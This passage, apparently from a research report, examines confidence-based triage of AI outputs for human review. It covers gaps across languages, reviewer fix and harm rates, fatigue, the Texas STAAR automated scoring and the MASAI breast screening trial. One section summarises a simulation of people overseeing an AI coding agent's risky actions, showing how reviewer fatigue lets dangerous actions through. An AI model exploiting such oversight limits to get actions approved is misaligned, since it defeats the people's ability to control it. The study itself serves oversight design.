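These figures also imply that the threshold protected Swahili speakers from errors at least as well as English speakers. About 34% of the Swahili answers were wrong, and about 32% were both wrong and sent to a person, so reviewers would have seen about 94% of the errors, compared with about 86% in English. But people had to handle 64% of the Swahili requests, and half of those answers were already right. With a fixed review budget, a single threshold could therefore fill the queue with correct answers in one language.

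Calibration error did not show how much the share of released requests differed between languages. In gpt-6-luna, calibration error differed by at most 1.8 points between English and any other language, while the share of released requests differed by up to 32 points. A model can be well calibrated in two languages and still give high-confidence answers much less often in one of them.

When each language had its own threshold, set to target 5% errors among released requests, each service still released 17 to 19 percentage points more of the new requests in English than of those in the average other language. Separate thresholds account for differences in calibration, so the remaining gap comes from lower accuracy, worse ranking or both. Setting reliable thresholds also took many labels. With 300 labels per language, a method that guarantees the 5% limit with 90% confidence found a usable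 threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's service, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

Translating every request into English first worked better at the fixed threshold of 0.9. It cut the gap on requests the model got right in both languages from 9–12 points to about 1 point. When each language had its own threshold for 5% errors, English still led by 7 to 14 points. Translation can also introduce errors. For gpt-6-luna in Swahili, the error rate among released requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

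Yao and colleagues also used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. When a service was right on both versions, it released the English translation more often than the original, by 25 to 33 points. The advantage for English is therefore not just an effect of testing on translations from English.

Most tests of the strongest models have covered only English. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions and finds that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. All the questions are in English, so a high score does not show that a model's confidence is useful in other languages.

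Unequal delay can also be deliberate. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use a model's uncertainty as a pretext for sending people it would rather not serve to human review. Some deferral rules send too many cases from rare classes to review without anyone intending it.

### When the ranking itself fails

The largest differences in ranking are between English and 16 African languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 multiple-choice questions in each language, professionally translated from English. The models answered about 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. With the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

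The gap has two possible explanations. The models' confidence may find errors less well in these languages, or it may rank hard questions poorly in any language, and more questions may be hard for the models in the African languages. Grimbly tried to separate these explanations by changing which English questions to compare with, measuring difficulty by the error rates of more than 5,000 other models on the English versions.

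1. Keeping only the hardest English questions, until accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages, brought the gap close to zero. Confidence was a poor guide on those questions in English as well. On the hardest tenth, English AUROC was only 0.54.
2. Comparing questions of equal difficulty in English left between 54% and 91% of the gap, depending on how the difficulty and the average were calculated. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty.

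The experiment therefore cannot show how much each explanation contributes. Someone allocating reviews mainly needs to know that confidence is a poor guide to which answers in these languages are wrong. The cause matters more to a developer, because if the questions are simply too hard, making the model more accurate should also improve the ranking.

Grimbly then calculated what share of questions in an African language a model could answer without review while keeping its error rate at or below its English rate. The share was 7.6%, compared with 50.8% if the same answers had been ranked perfectly, with every right answer above every wrong one. That upper limit is the accuracy in the African language divided by the accuracy in English. If 35% of answers are right and the English error rate is 31%, the model can release all the right answers and add wrong ones until 31% of the released answers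 are wrong, which happens at about 51% coverage. People would therefore have to review 924 of every 1,000 questions with the real ranking and about 490 with a perfect one.

Grimbly also recalibrated each model separately for each language. This cut the average calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not raise the share of questions the models could answer, because recalibration did not change the order of the scores. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), one model likewise had a small calibration error after rescaling but an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.60.

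Other ways of measuring confidence did not help. When the models stated their confidence in words, AUROC was 0.54 in the African languages and 0.71 in English. Three models answered each question 10 or 40 times, but when questions were ranked by how often the answers agreed, none could be released at the English error rate. Translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty.

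Larger models may not close the gap on their own. In one model family, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, and the difference in AUROC was wider at 32 billion than at 7 billion. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be far more accurate in these languages. The test also used multiple-choice questions translated from English, so the figures may not apply to free text or to questions originally written in an African language.

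### Testing a new ranking before relying on it

If confidence misses errors in some group, an operator may want to try another ranking, such as one based on how unusual an input is. But a new ranking takes reviews away from outputs the old one would have selected, and it may find fewer errors. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) presents a method that uses a small part of the budget to check whether it does.

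They developed it for software that detects attacks on computer networks, where a detector may confidently classify a new type of attack as harmless. Their new ranking looks for connections between devices that are unusual for the class the detector predicts, but the test would work with other rankings. It runs as follows:

1. Rank all cases by confidence and fill the review queue, as in ordinary triage.
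2. Use the new ranking to pick a block of cases from outside the queue, a third as large as the whole budget. Mark the same number of cases inside the queue that the new ranking considers least worth reviewing.
3. Pair each new case with a marked one, and have people review both cases in randomly chosen pairs.
4. Count how often only the new case was wrong and how often only the marked case was wrong. Pairs in which both or neither were wrong do not favour either ranking.
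5. After spending about 5% of the budget, estimate the probability that swapping the remaining pairs would correct more errors. Swap them if it is at least 95%, provided that at least three pairs favoured one side. Keep the old queue if it is below 5%. Otherwise check more pairs, up to about half of the budget, and keep the old queue if the result is still unclear.

Every review counts towards the budget, and reviewers correct any errors they find. But checking both cases in a pair takes up a review that would have gone to another case in the queue.

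In the running example, suppose the operator suspects that triage works poorly for B and proposes reviewing 333 random outputs from B's unreviewed part, of which 24% are wrong. These would replace 333 outputs from A at the more confident end of the queue, of which 10% are wrong. The first 25 pairs take 50 reviews. On average, only the output from B is wrong in about five pairs, and only the output from A in about two. That is not enough to reach 95%, so reviewers would check more pairs. A complete swap would lower the total from 390 errors to about 348, before accounting for the reviews used in the test, and would lower B's error rate from 21% to about 14%.

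Tao and Jiang tested the method on four network datasets, with one type of attack missing from the training data for each and a budget of 10% of the cases. The table shows the average number of errors corrected. Trust Score is an existing method that ranks cases by comparing their distances from known examples of each class.

| Data and unseen attack | Lowest confidence first | PairAudit | Trust Score | Share of budget spent on the test |
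|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 225 | 328 | 201 | 5.7% |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 | 5.0% |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 440 | 781 | 399 | 5.1% |
| TON, XSS | 383 | 463 | 550 | 6.9% |

PairAudit corrected more errors than confidence-based triage on all four, and most or all of the gain came from the unseen attacks. Trust Score did better than confidence-based triage on two of the four and worse on the other two. An operator could not have known in advance which would happen, which is the reason for running a test.

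The test also stopped a bad change on a non-security dataset, where the new ranking would have corrected 257 fewer errors than ordinary triage. The method dropped the new ranking after 66 reviews, about 5% of the budget, and finished only 23 corrections behind ordinary triage.

These results came from stored data with known labels. Tao and Jiang assumed that every review costs the same and that reviewers never make mistakes, and they chose the four tasks after the fact. The method also counts every corrected error equally. On the X-IIoTID data, it corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on familiar cases. An operator who wants to protect group B could count only B's errors when comparing the pairs.

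## Do reviewers correct errors equally well in every group?

In the running example, reviewers have mostly corrected 90% of the errors they saw in both groups without damaging any correct outputs. Suppose instead that B's outputs are in a language that most of the reviewers read poorly. In A they still fix 90% of errors and spoil only 1% of correct outputs, but in B they fix 40% of errors and spoil 10% of correct outputs. The number of errors that a random review removes on average is then

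- in A, 0.04 × 0.9 − 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.026
- in B, 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.025

B's error rate is still more than six times A's, but reviewing B no longer reduces the number of errors by more than reviewing A does. If reviewers check all 1,000 outputs in B, they fix 100 errors and introduce 75. That leaves 225 wrong outputs, a third of which were right before the review.

The table applies these rates to four ways of allocating 1,000 reviews. The two triage queues are the ones used earlier to show how confidence can favour one group.

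| Outputs that people review | Errors left, reviewers equally good in both groups | Errors left, reviewers worse in B | B's error rate, reviewers worse in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of each group | 555 | 584 | 24.8% |
| All of B | 385 | 585 | 22.5% |
| Least confident: 850 from A, 150 from B | 390 | 429 | 24.3% |
| Least confident: 600 from A, 400 from B | 390 | 499 | 21.0% |

Reviewing all of B was the best of the four choices and is now the worst. The two triage queues contain the same number of errors, but the queue with more of B's errors now leaves 70 more uncorrected. B's final error rate is also lower when reviewers check 400 of its outputs than when they check all 1,000. This is because a review in B helps only if the output's chance of being wrong exceeds d/(c + d) = 20%, and only 15% of the other 600 outputs are wrong.

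Min-max allocation would still assign the whole budget to B, but would reduce B's error rate only to 22.5%. If an operator retrained the model on the reviewed outputs from B, 225 out of 1,000 labels would be wrong.

The share of flagged errors that reviewers correct can matter as much as the AI's ability to find errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefit payments that an AI system has flagged. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged instead of 80%, review of AI flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Lowering the AI's chance of detecting an error from 80% to 60% also resulted in 17 jurisdictions reaching the target.

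### Measuring reviewers' accuracy

Poor reviewers also make a group's error rate hard to measure. If an operator counts an output as wrong whenever a reviewer changes it, the measured rate is

m = e·c + (1 − e)·d

This gives 4.6% in A, close to the true 4%, but 17.5% in B, where the true rate is 25%. B would seem to have less than four times A's error rate. An operator who knows the fix and harm rates can recover the true error rate as (m − d)/(c − d), which in B is 0.075/0.3 = 25%.

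The operator can estimate those rates by mixing in outputs whose right answer is already known, some correct and some wrong, and recording what reviewers do with them. Each group needs its own test, and a small test may give only a rough estimate. Suppose reviewers in B change 10 of 100 outputs known to be correct. The 95% interval for the harm rate then runs from about 5% to 18%. Random review in B does more harm than good if the harm rate is above 13.3%, so this test could not show whether to review B at random.

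### Differences between kinds of error

How often reviewers fix an AI's mistake depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's work but had chosen them by hand, so they controlled every error.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, which implies a harm rate of 79%. There were only ten tables, so these rates may not hold for other errors of the same kinds. Still, if most of the errors in a group's outputs require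 specialist knowledge to spot, a fix rate measured on all groups' outputs could be far too high for that group.

Participants also marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to enter the right figure each time. The half who had to do this missed more errors than the other half but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Having to retype almost all of a transcript might discourage corrections in the same way, though Beck and colleagues did not test transcripts.

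Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, so a bonus may do little to raise a group's low fix rate.

Seeing the AI's answer can make reviewers less likely to correct its errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who saw an incorrect recommendation tended to reach the right answer less often than people who reviewed the same cases unaided, though the differences were small.

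### Differences between groups of people

Some evidence from dermatology suggests that human experts also do worse on some groups. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower for skin of colour than for light skin in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the studies differed so much and only three used real clinical cases.

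*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger gaps. Board-certified dermatologists' first choice of diagnosis was right five percentage points less often on images of dark skin than on images of light skin. For primary care physicians, the gap was three points. Help from an AI system made primary care physicians more accurate on both skin tones, but it widened the gap because their accuracy improved more on light skin.

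The direction of the gap also depends on the disease. Ding and colleagues report that accuracy is lower in patients with skin of colour for skin cancers and cellulitis, but similar or higher for some fungal infections, perhaps because these infections are more common in those patients or change their pigment more visibly. An operator therefore can't assume that reviewers are weakest in the same groups as the model. None of the studies took place where most patients have skin of colour, so lack of practice may explain much of the gap. Lack of practice would be easier to fix than a difference in how hard the diseases are to see.

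### When the queue itself changes reviewers' accuracy

A reviewer with no weakness in any group may still become less accurate because of how the system selects cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first tested what kinds of cases three deferral methods send to people. One method uses the model's confidence, another compares that confidence with a prediction of human error, and the third trains the model and the deferral rule together.

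On chest X-rays, the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the model answered 90% of cases itself, the three methods sent 38%, 46% and 48% of the rare class to people. The model may well need help with rare cases, so this is not necessarily a fault. If the class was equally rare among the test images, it would still make up only about 12% to 16% of the cases people reviewed, a more even mix than a random sample would provide.

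The queue became much less balanced when the researchers made a common class scarce in the training data. For galaxy images, that class's share of the queue rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with the third. For hate speech, it rose from about half to 90–93% with all three. A group missing from the training data could fill a review queue in the same way.

Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether such a queue affects the people reviewing it. They analysed answers from 226 participants, who each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth after learning that a model had handed the images over. Smooth galaxies made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the images, depending on the participant's group. Participants received no feedback.

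Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 0.62 when they made up 90% of the images, 0.72 when they made up half and 0.79 when they made up 10%. The difference between 0.72 and 0.79 was not statistically significant. Participants were also least accurate on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority.

Average accuracy was 0.75 with a balanced queue and about 0.65 with either unbalanced one, but the overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant. The statistical test gave the two classes equal weight, so higher accuracy on the rare class offset lower accuracy on the common one. With 90% smooth galaxies, for example, accuracy was 0.62 on smooth and 0.86 on non-smooth, which averages 0.74. An operator would still see the ten-point drop, because most decisions in an unbalanced queue are about the common class.

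Psychologists have two accounts of how an unbalanced mix can affect judgement, and the accounts predict opposite results. The prevalence effect is a tendency to miss things that rarely appear, such as a weapon in an airport scanner or a tumour in a mammogram, and would make reviewers less accurate on the rare class. The test-taker's effect is a tendency to doubt a long run of identical answers when expecting a mixture. A student who has answered "A" five times in a row may change the next "A" to something else. This effect would make reviewers less accurate on the common class, as happened here.

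The accuracy figures also suggest that participants expected a more even mix. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they called only about 57% of them smooth. Pesenti and colleagues found further support in the unbalanced queues, where a switch to the other answer was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. This is weaker evidence, because long runs were more often runs of the common answer, and switching away from the common answer would usually be a mistake whatever the reason.

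The prevalence effect could still matter in other review queues. It appears mainly when the target makes up no more than about a tenth of the items, and only 4% of group A's outputs are wrong. Reviewers who check a random sample from A might miss more errors than reviewers who check a queue with many errors, so the 90% fix rate could be an overestimate for uniform review. The galaxy study does not test this, because participants classified images rather than looking for mistakes in an AI's answers.

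Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the queue may contain an uneven mix. Keeping some randomly chosen outputs in the queue would change the mix.

### When the model withholds its answer

In many deferral systems, the person does not see what the model would have answered. Planners often assume that the person will then decide as if the model did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and chose treatments.

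Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and six with it. The researchers selected 28 predictions on which the model was right only 10% of the time. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for those diagnoses.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | False positives | Missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
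| The model's mostly wrong predictions | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| A message that the model defers | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy but changed the kinds of mistakes clinicians made. They made fewer false diagnoses than they did without AI, but missed more real ones. The increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, but the increase of about 35% in missed treatments was. If a model defers mostly on one group of patients, that group could receive too little treatment even though clinicians' overall accuracy looks normal.

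When the model showed no score for a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that a missing score did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to the conditions that had a score. The experiment was an online survey, so doctors treating real patients might respond differently.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, raise a different objection to withholding predictions. Models are often less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so a rule that hides uncertain predictions sends a larger share of those groups to unaided human judgement. In lending, these applicants may wait longer, and their outcomes may depend more on which loan officer they get. Any prejudice the officer has also affects them more often than it affects applicants whose predictions the officer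 can see.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender could say its aim is to avoid errors, but a court would also consider whether less harmful methods were available, such as recalibrating the model or setting a separate threshold for each group.

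Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction, in which the reviewer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. This keeps everyone in the same process and preserves whatever information the prediction contains. The legal case for this is stronger than the evidence that it would improve decisions. A loan officer might ignore the flag or use it as a reason to refuse someone the model had tentatively approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most human overrides of a model either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

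The clinician experiment seems to give only limited support for hiding predictions. Showing them lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, but they were wrong 90% of the time and carried no warning. In the running example, about three-quarters of the 1,000 least confident outputs are right, so hiding them would discard many good answers. An operator could test showing and hiding predictions on a random part of the queue and compare fix and harm rates in each group.

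### Tired and overloaded reviewers

Fix and harm rates can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites 1997 data in which mammogram readers' recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But reviewers need not tire in a short session. Pesenti and colleagues saw no decline over 150 galaxies, which took about ten minutes.

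If reviewers get tired, the order of the queue affects which group gets better reviews. Suppose they check 500 random outputs from each group, fixing 90% of the errors in the first 500 and 60% in the rest, without damaging any correct outputs. They correct about 125 errors if they start with B and 93 if they start with A. An operator who sorts work by language could create this difference by accident.

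In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a simulation explores whether sending more cases to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. The cases are 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. The system approves low-risk actions automatically and sends the others to a person, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

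r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending too few actions to review lets dangerous ones through automatically, while sending too many tires the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when people review everything |
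|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says that the peak in safety follows directly from that choice. The peak also depends on the order of the reviews, because extra cases cause harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would never make this simulated system less safe. Even the most tired reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, while automatic approval catches none. The warning therefore applies most to services where people must decide each case as it arrives.

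Zhang and colleagues built a deferral rule that counts how many cases the reviewer has already taken, so it can save a fresh reviewer for harder cases. They tested it on simulated reviewers, using a score from 0 to 100 that averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. Trained for each fatigue pattern, the rule scored 0.8 points higher than the best alternative when reviewers stayed accurate and 5 points higher when they tired quickly. Mou and colleagues instead use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions, which can also capture recovery after a break. However, someone has to check those decisions soon afterwards, which takes more expert time.

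### Groups with few qualified reviewers

A German speaker usually cannot review outputs in Somali, so reviewers are not interchangeable when a single budget covers several languages. On social media, the supply of reviewers can vary widely by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, at the staffing levels Twitter reported for August to October 2023, about 25% of hateful tweets in German would reach human review, compared with 1% in Spanish. According to a summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, some smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of their users in the European Union.

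Volunteers do not necessarily solve the problem. On X, Community Notes lets users add context to misleading posts, but a note needs ratings from people with different political views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small-language community may have too few raters even if their views are representative.

With a shortage like this, the operator has to decide separately how each group of reviewers spends its time. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 reviews can come from people fluent in B's language, who fix 90% of errors there and spoil 1% of correct outputs. Each of their reviews in B removes 0.2175 errors on average. The other reviewers fix errors and spoil correct outputs at the rates from the start of this example, so they remove slightly more errors per review in A than in B. Putting the fluent reviewers on B and everyone else on A leaves about 564 errors.

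B's error rate would still be 22.8%, because fluent reviewers can check only a tenth of its outputs. Moving the other reviewers to B would lower its rate by only about two more percentage points. Hiring more fluent reviewers would be a better use of money, since each of their reviews in B removes as many errors as about eight ordinary reviews in A. If the operator wants the fewest errors overall, each of those reviews is worth up to about eight times the price of an ordinary one.

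## What triage has done in exam scoring, breast screening and content moderation

Most results so far come from stored data, simulated reviewers or short experiments. Texas uses triage to decide which school exam answers people mark, a large Swedish trial used it to decide which breast scans got a second reader, and social media platforms use it to decide which posts moderators see.

### Texas school exams

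A computer program has marked the short written answers and essays in Texas's STAAR reading exams since December 2023, and people independently mark at least a quarter of them. The state estimates that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026). Only people mark answers in the Spanish-language version of the exams (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023).

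The main evidence is Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9.7 million answers. The agency handled them as follows:

1. Answers that were blank, too short, mostly copied or mainly in Spanish got an automatic zero, and nobody reviewed them.
2. About 10% of the others went to people at random.
3. Answers with an unusual form, such as many words absent from the engine's training data, went to expert scorers.
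4. Answers in the lowest tenth by confidence went to people. Confidence here is a prediction of whether the engine's score will match the final human score.

Human scorers did not see the engine's score, and their score replaced it. They scored 28% of all answers. The share sent to them for low confidence was 16% instead of 10% because the agency retrained the engine on part of the random sample and sent scorers any answer that either version flagged.

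The table shows how often scores matched exactly, averaged over the exam questions. An essay's final score is usually the sum of two people's marks, so there is no comparable figure for how often the two agree.

| Type of answer | Engine matches final human score, random / low confidence | Two people match, random / low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 87.1% / 72.5% | 84.8% / 78.9% |
| Essays, ideas (0–6 points) | 54% / 38% | – |
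| Essays, language conventions (0–4 points) | 58% / 38% | – |

On short answers, human review changed the engine's score 12.9% of the time in the random sample and 27.5% of the time in the low-confidence group, or about twice as often. The gain was similar in the experiment on financial questions, where triage caught 1.6 to 1.9 times as many errors as random selection when humans reviewed 20% of the items.

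Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores, and people disagree about them too, so a changed score is not always a corrected error. A better test is whether people agree with each other more than the engine agrees with them. On low-confidence short answers, agreement between people was 6.4 percentage points higher than agreement between the engine and people, but on random short answers it was slightly lower. Reviewing random short answers was therefore useful mainly for measurement and training.

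This comparison somewhat favours the engine. Experts had settled some disagreements between scorers before the final score, which makes that score easier to match. The agency had also used about a quarter of the random short answers to retrain the engine, which probably raised agreement on them.

Sending answers with an unusual form to experts had mixed results. Experts marked about 65,000 answers with unfamiliar vocabulary and gave 97% to 100% of them a zero, depending on the question. The agency is considering whether to stop sending such answers to people. Experts also marked about 30,000 essays for which the engine's score looked odd, such as a high score for a very short essay. They gave 8% to 48% of these a zero for ideas, so the right score was much harder to predict and review was more useful.

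The random sample did not include essays that automatically received a zero, which were about 10% of all essays and 16% of third-grade essays. If the engine wrongly classified an essay as copied or too short, neither the random sample nor the low-confidence route would have caught the mistake.

### Results for English learners

The agency also compared the engine with human scorers for several groups of students in the random sample. Students still learning English provided 23% of the answers.

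| Students | One-point short answers | Two-point short answers | Essays, ideas | Essays, conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 95.6% | 78.4% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Economically disadvantaged | 95.6% | 78.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Black | 95.4% | 78.8% | 56.8% | 59.9% |
| Latino | 95.7% | 78.4% | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| White | 95.7% | 78.1% | 50.8% | 55.4% |

On short answers, the engine matched human scores about equally often in every group, but on essays it matched them more often for English learners than for white students. The essay difference may not mean the engine was more accurate for English learners, because both groups scored 0.87 for ideas on a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily. One of the eight two-point questions failed the agency's standard for English learners, and one failed it for boys.

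How well triage works for each group depends on whether the engine is less confident about the answers it scores wrongly. Equal overall agreement does not show this, and the agency reports no group results for the low-confidence route. English learners could have had more of their answers reviewed than other students, or fewer of their wrong scores caught.

The agency could check this without new marking, because every answer in the random sample already has a human score. The sample covers every confidence level and includes about 217,000 answers from English learners. Sorting each group's answers by confidence would show how many of its disagreements fall in the lowest tenth.

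Human scores are also an imperfect standard. If scorers mark English learners too harshly and the engine copies them, agreement will be high even though both are wrong, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Experts could reveal it by marking a sample of answers from all groups more carefully than ordinary scorers do.

Texas has published little else on the subject. Its study before the launch examined results for male, female, Black, Latino and white students but not English learners, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*. As of July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* listed automated-scoring studies for spring 2023 and spring 2024 but none for 2025 or 2026.

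A separate Texas speaking test gives some reason for concern. The Texas Tribune found that English learners' scores fell after 2018, when the state switched from a conversation with a teacher to a computer test scored by software. The format and the scoring changed together, so either could have caused the drop.

### What the rescoring figures mean

Schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca reports that requests on the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of the number of requests. The year before, the figure was 28%, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). One would expect the success rate to fall if districts had sent the most doubtful scores first.

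The 21% is too high to use as an error rate, because districts choose which tests to send for rescoring. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) gives the state's preferred figure, which is that fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed. That figure is too low, because nobody rescored most of the other answers.

Some scores would rise on review even if the first marking were as good as the second. In 2024, two human markers gave different scores to about 24% of two-point short answers. If the second score were higher in half of those cases, about 12% of randomly chosen answers would gain a point from a second human marking. Another 12% would lose one, but the state does not allow scores to fall on review, so the published results show only the increases.

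Texas districts challenged automated scoring in court and lost in July 2025. The court said that a rescore can show that a person and the scoring engine disagree, but not which of them is right.

Ordinary disagreement is a less convincing explanation for the third-grade results. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted. ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* reports that no third grader received full credit for the essay in 2025. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays would show whether the problem extended to students whose schools had not requested rescoring.

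The rescoring figures also do not show that people mark more accurately than the engine. People mark only about a quarter of answers, but they had given 42% of the scores that rose in 2026, and the engine had given the other 58%. However, people get the hardest answers, and districts may be more likely to appeal some kinds of score than others.

Appeals also help determine which tests are reviewed, but access to them is unequal. Districts pay $50 for each request that does not improve a score, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. Dallas sent 5,420 tests for review in 2025 and 35% improved, which implies a bill of about $176,000. A Dallas principal told the newspaper that the school's mostly low-income parents were unlikely to risk $50 themselves. Students in a district that does not appeal may therefore keep wrong scores that would have been corrected elsewhere.

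Since December 2025, Texas has also had people rescore essays without waiting for an appeal when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to a notice from the Texas Education Agency (2026). State law requires this only from the 2027–28 school year. Like the impact term in review value, the rule selects essays by the consequence of an error rather than its probability. An extra point matters much more near a boundary, where it can change whether a student passes, than in the middle of a performance level.

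Reviewers can also correct many answers at once by changing a marking rule. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed one-word and short-phrase answers, which the scoring engine does not mark. If experts decide to accept "ferst" for "first", the decision can apply to everyone who wrote it. The value of such a review depends on how many answers share the mistake.

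### Breast screening

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every breast scan. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without leaving more cancers undetected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

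In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk scans. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
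| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by 44.2%, to a little over one per woman.

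The main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, here 20% for interval cancers. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so the result meets the non-inferiority standard.

ecancer, a medical news site, reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the confidence interval extends from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the result does not establish that AI support reduces them. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size.

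The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% in the AI group. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening.

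Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, so finding more of them raises sensitivity without helping the women screened. But ecancer also reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, which suggests that some of the extra detections were useful.

### Why the trial does not isolate triage

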